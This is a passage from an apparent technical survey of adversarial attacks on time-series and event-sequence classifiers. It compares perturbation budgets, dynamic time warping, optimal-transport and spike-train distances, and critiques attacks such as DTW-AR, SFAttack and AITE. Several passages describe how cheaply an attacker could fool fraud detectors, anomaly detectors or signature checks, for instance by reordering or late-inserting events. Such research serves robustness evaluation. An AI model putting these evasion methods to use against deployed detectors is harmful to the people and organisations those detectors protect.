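However, scaling by the standard deviation includes the signal as well as the noise. A window with a large alignment peak has a large standard deviation, so it gets a large budget even if the monitor is no noisier than before. In a window that contains only noise, the budget is 12 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. If the noise follows a bell curve, about nine in ten samples differ from the mean by more than that. A budget set in the monitor's physical units, based on measurements taken while no peak is present, would avoid both problems.

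Even an accurately measured noise level only makes each change plausible on its own. Electronic noise randomly pushes some samples up and others down, while an attack can push all of them, up to 630 per channel, in whichever direction does the most harm. This resembles the largest-shift budget, which allows more total change as a sequence gets longer. A worst-case test at the noise level is therefore much harsher than ordinary noise.

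For the CERN network, the limit should be based on noise because the main concern there is natural disturbance. For a deliberate attacker, noise matters only if she needs to hide in it. Otherwise, her limit depends on how much she is willing to do, such as how many purchases a bank customer will make, or on the threshold that triggers an alarm.

### Testing more than one budget

Because any single budget is debatable, Fink and colleagues also measured accuracy at half and twice their chosen budget. They did the same for a version of the network they had trained further on attacked signals.

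| Network | No attack (%) | Half the budget (%) | Chosen budget (%) | Twice the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 39.2 |
| Trained on attacked signals | 94.3 | 91.9 | 86.2 | 57.8 |

The original network's accuracy falls by 8 points when the budget rises from half to full, and by another 40 when the budget is doubled again. If the noise estimate is too low by a factor of two, a network that seemed right four times in five is right only two times in five. Accuracy at the full budget alone would not show how much the result depends on that estimate.

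The gain from the extra training also depends on the budget. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 18.6 per cent, but that is with a budget of twice the estimated noise. At the chosen budget, the gain is 6.8 points.

Testing at a single budget can also hide differences between models. In the gesture results of Yu and colleagues, an attack with 4,000 moves fools all three networks about 99 per cent of the time, so they look equally weak. With 1,000 moves, it succeeds half as often against ResNet18 as against VGGSNN. The weakest network also changes with the budget, from VGGSNN at 1,000 moves to SpikingResformer at 2,000. Comparisons between attacks depend on the budget too. On the Wikipedia data, T-SPEAR lowered TGN's score by 2 points more than random interactions did at a 10 per cent budget, and by 6 points more at 30 per cent.

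Finally, testing several budgets can show that an attack has failed to find the worst case. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise with the budget. But when Yu and colleagues attacked the network trained on integer input with totals of 8,000, its accuracy rose from 40.6 to 43.4 per cent as the largest permitted shift grew from one slot to three. The attack at three slots must have missed changes found at one slot, so accuracy under the best possible attack at three slots is at most 40.6 per cent.

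## What changes when distance allows for stretching and shifting in time?

Most attacks on time series use a pointwise distance, which compares each step only with the same step in the other series. A small delay can then look like a large change. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the same pulse one step later, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, differ by 1 at steps 3 and 4, so their squared Euclidean distance is 2. Removing the pulse from the original series, which leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, gives a distance of only 1.

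Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the two series before comparing them. Because it can match one step of either series to several steps of the other, the delay between the two pulses adds nothing to their DTW distance, which is 0.

### How the alignment works

The algorithm fills in a table. Entry $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of series $X$ with the first $j$ steps of series $Z$:

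$$D(i,j) = \min\big(D(i-1,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j),\; D(i,\,j-1)\big) + d(X_i, Z_j)$$

Here $d$ is the cost of matching two steps, for example their squared difference. The three options in the minimum are to move on in both series, to use $Z_j$ again, or to use $X_i$ again. This is the table for the two pulses, with the original series down the side and the delayed one along the top:

| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
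|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |

The bottom right entry is the DTW distance, and the bold cells form the alignment path. The second zero of the original matches two zeros of the delayed series, the two pulses match each other, and the last two zeros of the original both match the final zero of the delayed series.

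An alignment path $P$ must start at the first step of both series, end at the last step of both, never go backwards and never skip a step. DTW is the lowest total cost of any such path:

$$DTW(X,Z) = \min_P \sum_{(i,j)\in P} d(X_i, Z_j)$$

The diagonal path matches each step with the step of the same number, which gives the pointwise distance.

DTW ignores only some changes in timing. It must match the ends of the two series to each other, so moving a pulse from step 1 to step 2 gives a DTW distance of 1. Doubling the height of the pulse gives a distance of 1 under both measures.

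### The case for DTW

Belkhouja and colleagues made the main case for DTW in 2022. They argue that pointwise limits forbid harmless shifts and also let in series that belong to a different class. For example, a squared Euclidean budget of 1 lets an attack erase the pulse but not delay it by a single step. If the class is "contains a pulse", this budget allows a change that alters the class and forbids one that doesn't. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first complaint with a small shift that raises the pointwise distance from 0.2 to 1.4 and leaves the DTW distance at 0.2.

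Belkhouja and colleagues support their second complaint with WISDM, a dataset of human movements. Some series from different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, yet PGD and FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70 per cent of the series.

They also plotted the classes by multidimensional scaling, which draws each series as a dot and keeps the distances between dots as close as possible to the distances between the series. On the SC dataset, the classes overlap under Euclidean distance but form much clearer clusters under DTW. Two other pointwise measures, the sum of the absolute differences and the largest single difference, also mix the classes.

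SC is a favourable example for DTW, though. It appears to be the synthetic control dataset, which *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) describes as simulated. Its classes are general shapes, such as a rising trend or a sudden jump, and the timing of the jump doesn't affect the class.

The paper's appendix includes a more demanding test using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each series the label of the closest training series by DTW. Its accuracy is the share of series that belong to the same class as that neighbour. The table compares this classifier with a convolutional network on the five datasets used for the main attack experiments.

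| Data | Nearest neighbour by DTW (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 38 | 40 |
| Epilepsy | 56 | 95 |
| ERing | 85 | 94 |
| Heartbeat | 63 | 70 |
| RacketSports | 75 | 86 |

On the Epilepsy data, a series' nearest neighbour by DTW had a different label 44 per cent of the time. That neighbour may be much further away than any attack would move the series, and Euclidean neighbours might have different labels even more often. But the neat clusters in the SC plot don't extend to all the data that Belkhouja and colleagues attacked.

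### A larger set at the same budget

Their first theorem compares the two perturbation sets at the same budget $\delta$:

$$\{X' : DTW(X,X') \le \delta\} \supset \{X' : \|X - X'\|_2^2 \le \delta\}$$

The diagonal, which gives the squared Euclidean distance, is one of the paths DTW permits. DTW uses the path with the smallest total, so its distance can't exceed the squared Euclidean distance. A DTW budget therefore allows every perturbation that a squared Euclidean budget of the same size allows.

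The theorem needs two corrections. First, $d$ must be the squared difference. Belkhouja and colleagues used ordinary norms in their experiments, and with these the diagonal alignment gives a sum of unsquared differences. If an attack raises each value in a series of ten zeros to 0.1, the squared differences add up to 0.1 but the unsquared differences add up to 1.0. The change is therefore within a squared Euclidean budget of 0.5 but outside a DTW budget of 0.5.

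Second, according to the theorem, the DTW set is always strictly larger, but for a flat series the two sets are the same. Every altered value has to match the same constant, so stretching the series doesn't reduce the distance.

The second exception shows that how much change a DTW budget allows depends on the series. Delaying a pulse of height $h$ by one step gives a squared Euclidean distance of $2h^2$, which is 2 for a height of 1 and 200 for a height of 10. The DTW distance is 0 at either height. No fixed conversion between the two budgets holds for every series, so attacks with equal budgets aren't necessarily equally strong. If a DTW attack does more damage than a Euclidean one at the same $\delta$, this may simply be because its budget allowed larger changes.

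The theorem also weakens the complaint that a Euclidean budget admits series from other classes, because a DTW budget of the same size admits them too. At $\delta = 1$, for example, both sets contain the flat line with the pulse erased. The advantage of DTW is that the designer can lower the budget without losing the shifts. At $\delta = 0.5$, a DTW attack can still delay the pulse but can no longer erase it. The result therefore depends on the attack's budget, and Belkhouja and colleagues give no number for theirs.

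The theorem also doesn't show that the extra series keep their label. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) addresses that question more directly by dividing an altered series' distance from the average of its original class by its distance from the average of the class the model now predicts, after adjusting for how spread out each class is. A ratio above 1 means the series is now closer to the predicted class than to its original one, so the model's new answer is hardly a mistake. But these distances and averages are calculated point by point, which works badly for patterns that shift in time. For example, the average of the two pulses at the start of this section is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, which matches neither pulse.

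### Changes that cost nothing

Some changes to a series alter its meaning but leave its dynamic time warping (DTW) distance from the original at 0. Suppose a series of ten steps has pulses of height 1 at steps 3 and 6 and zeros elsewhere. Moving the second pulse to step 8 widens the spacing from 3 steps to 5. DTW can still align each pulse with its counterpart and zeros with zeros, so the distance is 0.

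If the pulses are heartbeats, the rhythm has changed. In atrial fibrillation, the condition featured in one of the five datasets, the spacing between beats becomes irregular. Without a limit on the alignment, DTW can't distinguish a regular series of identical beats from an irregular one with the same number of beats.

Changing how long a value lasts also adds nothing to the DTW distance. For example, the distance between the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 is 0. If the values are a household's power use, total consumption is three times as high in the second series.

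The usual remedy is a warping window $w$, which lets steps $i$ and $j$ match only if $|i-j| \le w$. Liu and colleagues use a window of 4 for series of 50 steps. With $w = 0$, only the diagonal path is left and DTW becomes the pointwise distance. Widening the window only adds paths, so the distance can only fall or stay the same. The designer then has two budgets, $w$ for timing and $\delta$ for the remaining differences in value.

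The next table gives the cost of three changes to the series with pulses at steps 3 and 6, using squared differences.

| New pulse positions | New spacing | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | No window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a window of 1, moving one pulse by two steps increases the distance. Moving each pulse one step in opposite directions changes the spacing by the same amount but adds no distance. Delaying the whole pattern by two steps adds a distance of 2, even though the rhythm stays the same. Because the window limits only when each pulse occurs, the spacing between two pulses can still change by up to $2w$ steps. With the window used by Liu and colleagues, that is up to eight steps out of 50, and a spike of one step can grow into a plateau of nine. Where rhythm defines the class, the designer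 needs a separate limit on how much the gaps between pulses can change.

An ordinary window also treats earlier and later shifts equally, although a live attacker can delay a signal but cannot move it earlier, because it has not arrived yet. A one-sided window would fix this by letting step $i$ of the original match only steps $i$ to $i+w$ of the altered series. Delaying the pulse by one step would still give a distance of 0, but moving it one step earlier would give a distance of 2.

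DTW is also not a true distance, because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For the series A = 0, 1, 1, 2, B = 0, 1, 2, 2 and C = 0, 2, 2, 2, the DTW distance is 0 from A to B and 1 from B to C. But it is 2 from A to C, because each of A's two ones has to match a 0 or a 2, which adds 1 to the distance. An attack that works in stages therefore has to check its budget by comparing the result with the original, since the distances of the stages can add up to less than the total change.

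### Attacking along a random alignment

A gradient attack on a DTW budget has a technical problem. The minimum in the recursion is not smooth, because the best path can switch abruptly as the series changes. Soft-DTW replaces it with a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{softmin}(a,b,c) = -\gamma \log\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma} + e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

The smaller $\gamma$ is, the closer the soft minimum in soft-DTW comes to the true minimum. For the values 0, 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.1$, it gives −0.07 instead of 0. The soft-DTW distance between a series and itself can therefore be negative, so a perturbation budget doesn't carry over between DTW and soft-DTW.

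Soft-DTW still fills in the whole table at every iteration, and an attack may need thousands of iterations. For the Heartbeat data, with 405 steps per series, the table has 164,025 entries. DTW-AR, the attack by Belkhouja and colleagues, instead picks one random alignment path at the start and keeps it. A path through that table has at most 809 cells, so the work per iteration grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square. They report that each iteration was orders of magnitude faster than with standard DTW or two accelerated versions.

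The shortcut of measuring distance along one random path cannot underestimate the DTW distance, because DTW takes the smallest total over all paths. If an altered series is 0.8 from the original along the random path, its DTW distance from the original is at most 0.8.

Belkhouja and colleagues go further and claim that when the attack minimises the cost along its path, that cost equals the DTW distance. A small example contradicts this. Suppose the original series is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the path matches the second altered step with both the second and the third original step. The altered value's differences from 0 and 1 add up to at least 1, so the path's cost is at least 1. The unchanged series reaches this minimum, but its DTW distance from itself is 0. On ECG200, a set of heart recordings, Belkhouja and colleagues found that the best path approached the random one during the attack, so the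 bound may often be tight in practice.

Attacking the same series along different paths also gave different results, at least 87 per cent of which were more than 0.1 apart in Euclidean distance. This variety is useful for training a model to resist such attacks.

The attack minimises a sum of two terms. One falls until the model prefers the label chosen by the attacker by a margin of 5. The other is

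$$\alpha_1\, dist_P(X, X') - \alpha_2\, dist_{diag}(X, X')$$

where $dist_P$ is the cost along the random path and $dist_{diag}$ the cost along the diagonal. The minus sign rewards changes that are large by pointwise distance, in order to find examples that a pointwise attack would miss.

This term is a penalty, and the published algorithm has no step that rejects a result outside the budget. With both weights set to 0.5, as in the attacks, the penalty doesn't always grow when the DTW cost does. Suppose the random path matches an altered step with an original value of 1, while the diagonal matches it with an original value of 0. If the altered value is 1, the costs along the random path and the diagonal are 0 and 1. If it is 5, they are 4 and 5. The difference is −1 both times, so the penalty is the same although the cost along the random path has risen from 0 to 4.

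Belkhouja and colleagues also had to restrict the random paths, excluding those near a corner of the table. Such a path matches a few steps of one series with many steps of the other, and they show that it can produce a series that looks nothing like the original. Excluding these paths amounts to a loose warping window, and the need to do so is evidence that a good alignment doesn't guarantee a similar series.

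### How well the attack worked

When the attacker had the model's parameters, DTW-AR made the model predict the chosen label for every series in the five datasets. Because the attack had no enforced budget, this result shows that it can reach any label, but not the smallest change that would work.

Belkhouja and colleagues also tested the examples on models the attacker had no access to. The table gives their results for a recurrent network (LSTM) and a transformer.

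| Data | LSTM correct, no attack (%) | LSTM gives attacker's label (%) | Transformer correct, no attack (%) | Transformer gives attacker's label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26 | 97 | 22 | 95 |
| Epilepsy | 61 | 89 | 61 | 85 |
| ERing | 74 | 98 | 38 | 73 |
| Heartbeat | 73 | 65 | 71 | 91 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 91 | 66 | 73 |

These are high rates for an attack that has to produce one particular wrong label on an unfamiliar model. The models may share a weakness to changes in timing, or the altered series may have taken on real features of the target class, in which case the new predictions are correct. Belkhouja and colleagues gave every altered series the label of its original, so their figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The AtrialFibrillation row is weak evidence in any case, because both models already misclassified about three quarters of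 the series before the attack.

Training the models on PGD examples lowered the attack's success by 4 to 14 percentage points for the LSTM and by up to 20 for the transformer. The training used a mild form of PGD, with a budget below 1, because larger changes reduced accuracy and risked altering the meaning of the series.

For adversarial training, Belkhouja and colleagues compared DTW-AR with an existing method that randomly stretches a series by deleting some points and resampling the rest to the original length.

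| Data | Trained on random stretching: no attack (%) | Same, on DTW-AR examples (%) | Trained on DTW-AR: no attack (%) | Same, on DTW-AR examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 42 | 29 | 42 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 90 | 26 | 98 | 96 |
| ERing | 90 | 43 | 96 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 20 | 75 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 52 | 86 | 92 |

In four of the five datasets, the networks trained on DTW-AR did better on attacked series than on clean ones. That can't happen under the strongest possible attack, because the attacker could always leave a series unchanged. The retrained networks were probably tested on examples that had fooled the original network, as in Belkhouja and colleagues' other training experiments, rather than on new attacks. They may also have learned to recognise traces that the attack leaves behind. Either way, the 96 per cent on the Heartbeat data doesn't measure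 the network's resistance to a new attack.

The accuracy on clean series is more informative. Ordinary training gave 40, 95, 94, 70 and 86 per cent on the five datasets. Training on series altered by DTW-AR raised accuracy by up to 5 points and lowered it on none of the datasets. This is the paper's best evidence that most of the altered series still belonged to their original class, since training on many mislabelled series would probably have lowered accuracy.

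Random stretching, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on it by at most 3 points, while DTW-AR lowered their accuracy by 13 to 64 points. So ordinary variation in timing doesn't account for the drop that DTW-AR causes.

### Timing in more recent attacks

Liu and colleagues, who built an anomaly detector with a proven guarantee under DTW, tested an undefended detector against the DTW-AR attack with a stated DTW budget of 1.0. The undefended detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed anomalies and false alarms, dropped from 0.896 to 0.694 on spacecraft data, from 0.575 to 0.253 on server data, and from 0.682 to 0.084 on a series from a public archive. The researchers did not run a pointwise attack on it for comparison, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from changes in timing.

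Other recent papers use DTW only to score an attack that worked under a different limit. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, limit the Euclidean size of the change. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates on the stretch of the series that best separates the classes and filters out slow drifts, which people notice more easily than rapid jitter. These are some of their results for heart recordings and one of the networks:

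| Attack | Success (%) | Euclidean distance | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.23 | 15.82 | 215.74 |
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 78.30 | 14.90 | 244.18 |
| PGD | 84.63 | 13.28 | 194.32 |
| SFAttack | 83.47 | 10.34 | 150.50 |

FGSM makes a larger change than BIM by Euclidean distance but a smaller one by DTW, so which attack looks stealthier depends on the measure. SFAttack scores lowest on both, but its low DTW score adds little information. Any attack with a small pointwise distance also has a small DTW distance, because DTW can always match each point to the one at the same time step. The scale of the numbers is also unclear. Gu and colleagues state a Euclidean budget of 0.25 for all attacks but report Euclidean distances from 4.59 to 24.12.

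*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) likewise argues that time series need a broader constraint than pointwise differences. It adds a term to the attack's objective rather than using an elastic distance. The term is meant to make the changes harder for people and anomaly detectors to notice.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) presents the most direct recent attack on timing, which does not use DTW. The method, AITE, attacks models that recognise a character from the path of the pen. At each iteration, it deletes the point that most supports the correct answer and inserts a new one, halfway between two neighbours, where the path matters least, so the length stays the same. It repeats this until the model's answer changes or it reaches its iteration limit, and it never adds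 noise to the points.

Edits like these differ greatly in size under the two distances. Suppose the pen moves along a line through 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. Deleting 7 and inserting 1.5 gives 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9. The points between the two edits shift one place later, so the squared Euclidean distance is 5.25. The DTW distance is only 1.25, because only the inserted and deleted points lack an exact match. Placing the edits further apart in a longer series increases the Euclidean distance but not the DTW distance.

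Tamura and colleagues designed the attack on one convolutional network and then tried the results once on three other models. The table gives recognition accuracy on a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

| Attack | Network used for the design (%) | Another convolutional network (%) | Recurrent network (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
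| None | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 75.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| C&W | 0.71 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| AITE | 29.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

C&W almost always fools the network it was designed on but barely affects the transformer. AITE is less effective against that first network but halves the transformer's accuracy. The table shows that these models depend on timing in ways that noise attacks largely fail to exploit. It doesn't show that AITE does more damage for the same amount of change, because one budget limits the number of edits and the other limits the size of the noise.

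The two kinds of attack also cause different mistakes. On handwritten digits, AITE tends to make the model classify a 2 as a 4, while PGD and C&W tend to make it classify a 2 as a 7. Sometimes one deletion and one insertion are enough to cause a misclassification.

To check that the characters still looked the same, Tamura and colleagues drew them as images and compared the pixels. On digits and Latin letters, AITE scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, while most of the noise attacks scored about 0.5 to 0.6. But the images don't show the speed of the pen. If a tablet records the pen's position at a fixed rate, a deleted point looks like a sudden acceleration and an inserted one like a pause. These edits hardly matter for reading a letter, but they could change the correct answer when verifying a signature, because stroke speed can help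 expose a forger.

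## How can distance be measured when events or symbols move, appear or disappear?

Dynamic time warping suits series that have a value at every step. An event sequence has nothing between its events, so a distance has to work out which event of the original became which event of the altered log. DTW blurs this because it can match one event with several. Distances for events instead pair each event with at most one event of the other sequence. They then add up the cost of the time moved, the marks changed and the events left without a partner:

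$$D = \min_M \Big[\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \big(|t_i - t'_j| + \rho\,\mathbb{I}[c_i \neq c'_j]\big) + \kappa\,u(M)\Big]$$

$M$ is a set of pairs in which no event appears twice, $\rho$ is the penalty for changing a mark, $\kappa$ is the penalty for an unpaired event, and $u(M)$ is the number of unpaired events. The minimum is an optimal transport distance, the smallest total penalty for moving the events of one sequence onto those of the other. Many papers call it the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance.

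### Pairing by time or by mark

As Yan explained, pairing events in time order gives the smallest total time shift when marks don't matter and both sequences have the same number of events. In the running example, if B moves from 2.0 to 2.5, the original log has three events before 2.4 and the altered log has two, so every pairing must move at least one event across 2.4. Pairing in time order moves only as many events across any moment as the difference in counts requires, so no other pairing can have a smaller total shift.

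*Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models* (Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2017) proves the same result by swapping partners between two matched pairs at a time. It also shows that the total cost is the area between two curves, each counting the events so far in one sequence. In the example, the altered log is one event behind from 2.0 to 2.5, so the area is 0.5.

Another pairing can cost the same as pairing events in time order, so their proof is not quite right that every other pairing costs strictly more. For example, pairing in time order might move one event from 2.0 to 2.3 and another from 2.3 to 2.5, for a total cost of 0.5. Leaving the event at 2.3 in place and moving the other from 2.0 to 2.5 also costs 0.5.

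Marks break this tie, because pairing the events in time order matches B with C and C with B, which adds two mark penalties, while pairing B with B and C with C adds none. The table compares three changes, with $\kappa$ set high enough that leaving events unpaired never lowers the distance.

| Change | Times only | Position by position, with marks | Optimal matching, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
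| B moves to 2.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| B moves to 2.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 + 2\rho$ | 0.5 |
| B and C exchange times | 0 | $2\rho$ | 0.6 or $2\rho$, whichever is less |

In the last row the list of times stays the same, so a distance based only on times is zero. When marks are included, the edits that give the smallest total depend on $\rho$. If changing a mark adds less than 0.3 to the distance, relabeling both events gives a smaller total than moving each of them by 0.3.

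Chakraborty and colleagues call their position-by-position measure a Wasserstein distance and cite Xiao and colleagues for it. But Xiao and colleagues left marks to future work, and the second row shows that pairing events in time order does not always give the smallest total distance once differences in marks are counted.

### When is a change of order a large change?

The choice between 0.5 and $0.5 + 2\rho$ depends on the application. In the bank log, B is a password change and C is a payment. A thief may change the password to lock the owner out and then pay, while a customer who pays and then changes the password may just be careful. Reversing the two events could change the right label, so a distance of 0.5 looks too small. In a grocery log, the order in which the cashier scans milk and bread carries almost no information, so adding two mark penalties would overstate a harmless change.

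Optimal matching adds no separate penalty for changing the order of events. Moving B from 2.29 to 2.31 adds only 0.02 to the distance, even though the model's output may change sharply when B passes C. An attacker can therefore reorder close events while using little of a budget set on this distance.

Counting wrong positions penalizes changes in order, but only crudely. If B moves past three As, BAAA becomes AAAB, and two positions are wrong. If B moves past A, C and D, BACD becomes ACDB, and all four are wrong. A designer who cares about order could use optimal matching and add a penalty for each pair of events whose order is reversed. Both moves would then get three penalties.

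### Events without a partner

Comparing by position works even less well when an attacker inserts an event. Adding C at 1.5 turns A, B, C, A into A, C, B, C, A, so the marks at three of the original four positions no longer match. Optimal matching pairs each of the four old events with itself at zero distance and adds $\kappa$ for the new one, provided $\kappa$ is small enough that no other pairing gives a smaller total.

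Xiao and colleagues, who ignore marks, penalize each unpaired event by the time left until the end of the observation window, $T$. If the window ends at 6.0, the penalty is 4.5 for an event added at 1.5 and 0.5 for one added at 5.5. With this penalty, the distance is still the area between the two counting curves, because an added event puts one curve a step above the other until the window ends.

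They designed the distance to train a model that generates event sequences. The model learns to turn random events into realistic ones by reducing the Wasserstein distance between two *distributions* of sequences, which is calculated from distances between individual sequences. *Wasserstein convergence rates for empirical measures of point processes* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the distance between distributions from a finite sample. An attack on a single log needs only the distance between two sequences.

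Xiao and colleagues trained one recurrent network using the distance as its training signal and another of the same kind on likelihood. The network trained on the distance reproduced the rate of events more closely on all four real datasets. Its deviation was much lower for hospital visits (0.122 against 0.686) and slightly lower for stock trades (0.303 against 0.347).

If this distance were used to limit attacks, the most harmful insertions would use almost none of the budget. In the Hawkes process used earlier, where each event raises the intensity by $0.8e^{-s}$ after $s$ hours, an event inserted at 5.9 raises the intensity at 6.0 by 0.72, while one inserted at 1.5 raises it by 0.009. The early event uses 45 times as much of the budget and has about one eightieth of the effect. Extending the window to 24 hours would increase the early event's distance from 4.5 to 22.5 without changing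 anything in the log.

### The price of moving an event

Victor and Purpura had already proposed a fixed penalty in 1997, in *Metric-space analysis of spike trains*. They wanted to know whether neurons carry information in the timing of their spikes or only in the number. In their spike-time distance, adding or deleting a spike has a penalty of 1, and moving one by $\Delta t$ has a penalty of $q|\Delta t|$, where $q$ is the penalty per unit of time.

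Deleting a spike and inserting it elsewhere costs 2, so this is cheaper than moving it whenever $|\Delta t| > 2/q$. For B's move from 2.0 to 2.5, the results are:

| $q$ (per hour) | Cost of moving B by 0.5 | Cost of deleting and reinserting B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

At $q = 0$ the distance depends only on the number of events, so an attacker could move all of them anywhere without adding to the distance. As $q$ grows without limit, any two events at different times count as different, however close they are.

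A budget on this distance combines two budgets from the section on counting changes. It works like a limit on the total shift when moves are short, and like a limit on the number of events moved when moves are longer than $2/q$, because each of those adds 2 to the distance however far the event moves. With $q = 1$ per hour and a budget of 2, an attacker can move twenty events by six minutes each, or one event by a week.

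The algorithm fills in a table much like the one for DTW:

$$G(i,j) = \min\big(G(i-1,j) + 1,\; G(i,j-1) + 1,\; G(i-1,j-1) + q|t_i - t'_j|\big)$$

The first two options leave an event unpaired and add 1 to the distance, whereas DTW would reuse an event. Unlike DTW, the resulting distance obeys the triangle inequality.

Victor and Purpura also describe how to choose $q$ from data. For each of many values of $q$, they assigned each recorded response to the stimulus whose other responses were closest on average, then measured how much information the assignments carried about the true stimuli. In simulated recordings where only the firing rate differed and the exact times were random, $q = 0$ worked best, as expected. An attack designer could run the same test with class labels in place of stimuli, to see how precisely timing matters for the label before choosing the penalty for moving events.

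### Prices for marks, additions and deletions

To handle several neurons at once, Victor and Purpura add a penalty for changing which neuron a spike came from. The neuron is the mark here. When the penalty is low, the distance depends mainly on when spikes occur, and raising it makes the distance depend more on which neuron fired.

*Imputing Missing Events in Continuous-Time Event Streams* (2019) rules out relabelling by pairing only events with the same mark. The problem then splits into one small problem per mark, and within each mark the pairs can again follow time order. This makes the distance quick to compute. It also means that the order of B and C doesn't matter in itself, because the calculation never compares them.

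The same paper uses one price for both insertions and deletions. Later work on forecasting shows how arbitrary that price can be: *Interacting Diffusion Processes for Event Sequence Forecasting* (2023) averages the distance over seven prices from 0.05 to 4. In the running example, with times in hours, the choice of price reverses which change is larger:

| Price of an unpaired event | B moves by 0.5 | B disappears |
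|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

With a deletion penalty of 0.05, deleting the password change counts as a smaller change than delaying it by half an hour, but with a penalty of 4, it counts as eight times as large a change as the delay. Averaging over seven penalties is reasonable for scoring forecasts, but setting a perturbation budget requires choosing one.

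*Metrics and barycenters for point pattern data* (Müller, Schuhmacher and Mateu, 2019) places several of these distances in one family, which it applies to crime locations. The method adds dummy events to the shorter list until both lists have the same length. A pair that includes a dummy counts as $\kappa$, and any other pair counts as at most $2\kappa$. A standard algorithm for assigning workers to jobs then finds the best pairing. For two lists of $n$ points, the number of steps grows as $n^3$, compared with $n^6$ for an earlier method, so 100 points take roughly a million steps instead of a trillion.

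They also define a relative version, which divides the distance by the number of events in the longer list. A false event in a list of 500 then counts about a hundredth as much as one in a list of five.

Müller and colleagues set equal penalties for adding and deleting because a true distance must be the same in both directions, but they note that the calculation also works with different penalties. Different penalties are often better for attacks, since an attack only goes from the original to the altered sequence. If a relay can add packets but never drop them, the penalty for deletion is infinite. The delay-only rule likewise makes the penalty for moving an event earlier infinite.

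### Charging for gaps

With pulses at steps 3 and 6, DTW without a window could not distinguish a delay of the whole pattern from a change in rhythm. Victor and Purpura's spike-interval distance can, because it charges for changes in the gaps between events. Take $q = 0.5$ per step and ignore the gaps before the first pulse and after the last, which the recording cuts short:

| New pulse positions | New spacing | Spike-time distance | Spike-interval distance |
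|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The spike-time distance is largest for the one change that preserves the intervals between later events, a delay that shifts them all equally. The difference between the spike-time and spike-interval distances grows with the length of the sequence. If a delay of 0.01 hours shifts all 500 later events, the spike-time distance is $5q$, but the spike-interval distance is only $0.01q$ because just one interval has changed.

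Moving one event changes two gaps, so the spike-interval distance can be up to twice the spike-time distance. Limiting the spike-time distance therefore also limits how much the gaps change, but events can still move far in time if only the spike-interval distance is limited.

A distance measure can also ignore a common delay by subtracting it. *SpikeShip*, a method for finding firing patterns in recordings of many neurons, first finds the way to align each neuron's spikes with the least total movement, then subtracts the common shift that minimizes the remaining movement. It also gives each neuron's spikes a total weight of 1, so firing twice as often in the same pattern doesn't increase the distance. That suits a search for patterns, but it would be dangerous in a fraud detector, where the difference between one payment and ten may be what matters most.

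### Moving mass along a time series

Transport distance can also compare time series. If no value is negative, each value can stand for an amount of mass at that step, and the distance is the amount moved times the number of steps it moves. Delaying a pulse of height 1 by $k$ steps gives a distance of $k$, so transport distance grows steadily with the delay, unlike the squared Euclidean distance or DTW.

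Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, built an attack on this idea. For a series with one variable, the cost has a closed form:

$$W(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i} u_j - \sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j\Big|$$

The inner sums are running totals, so the result is again the area between two cumulative curves.

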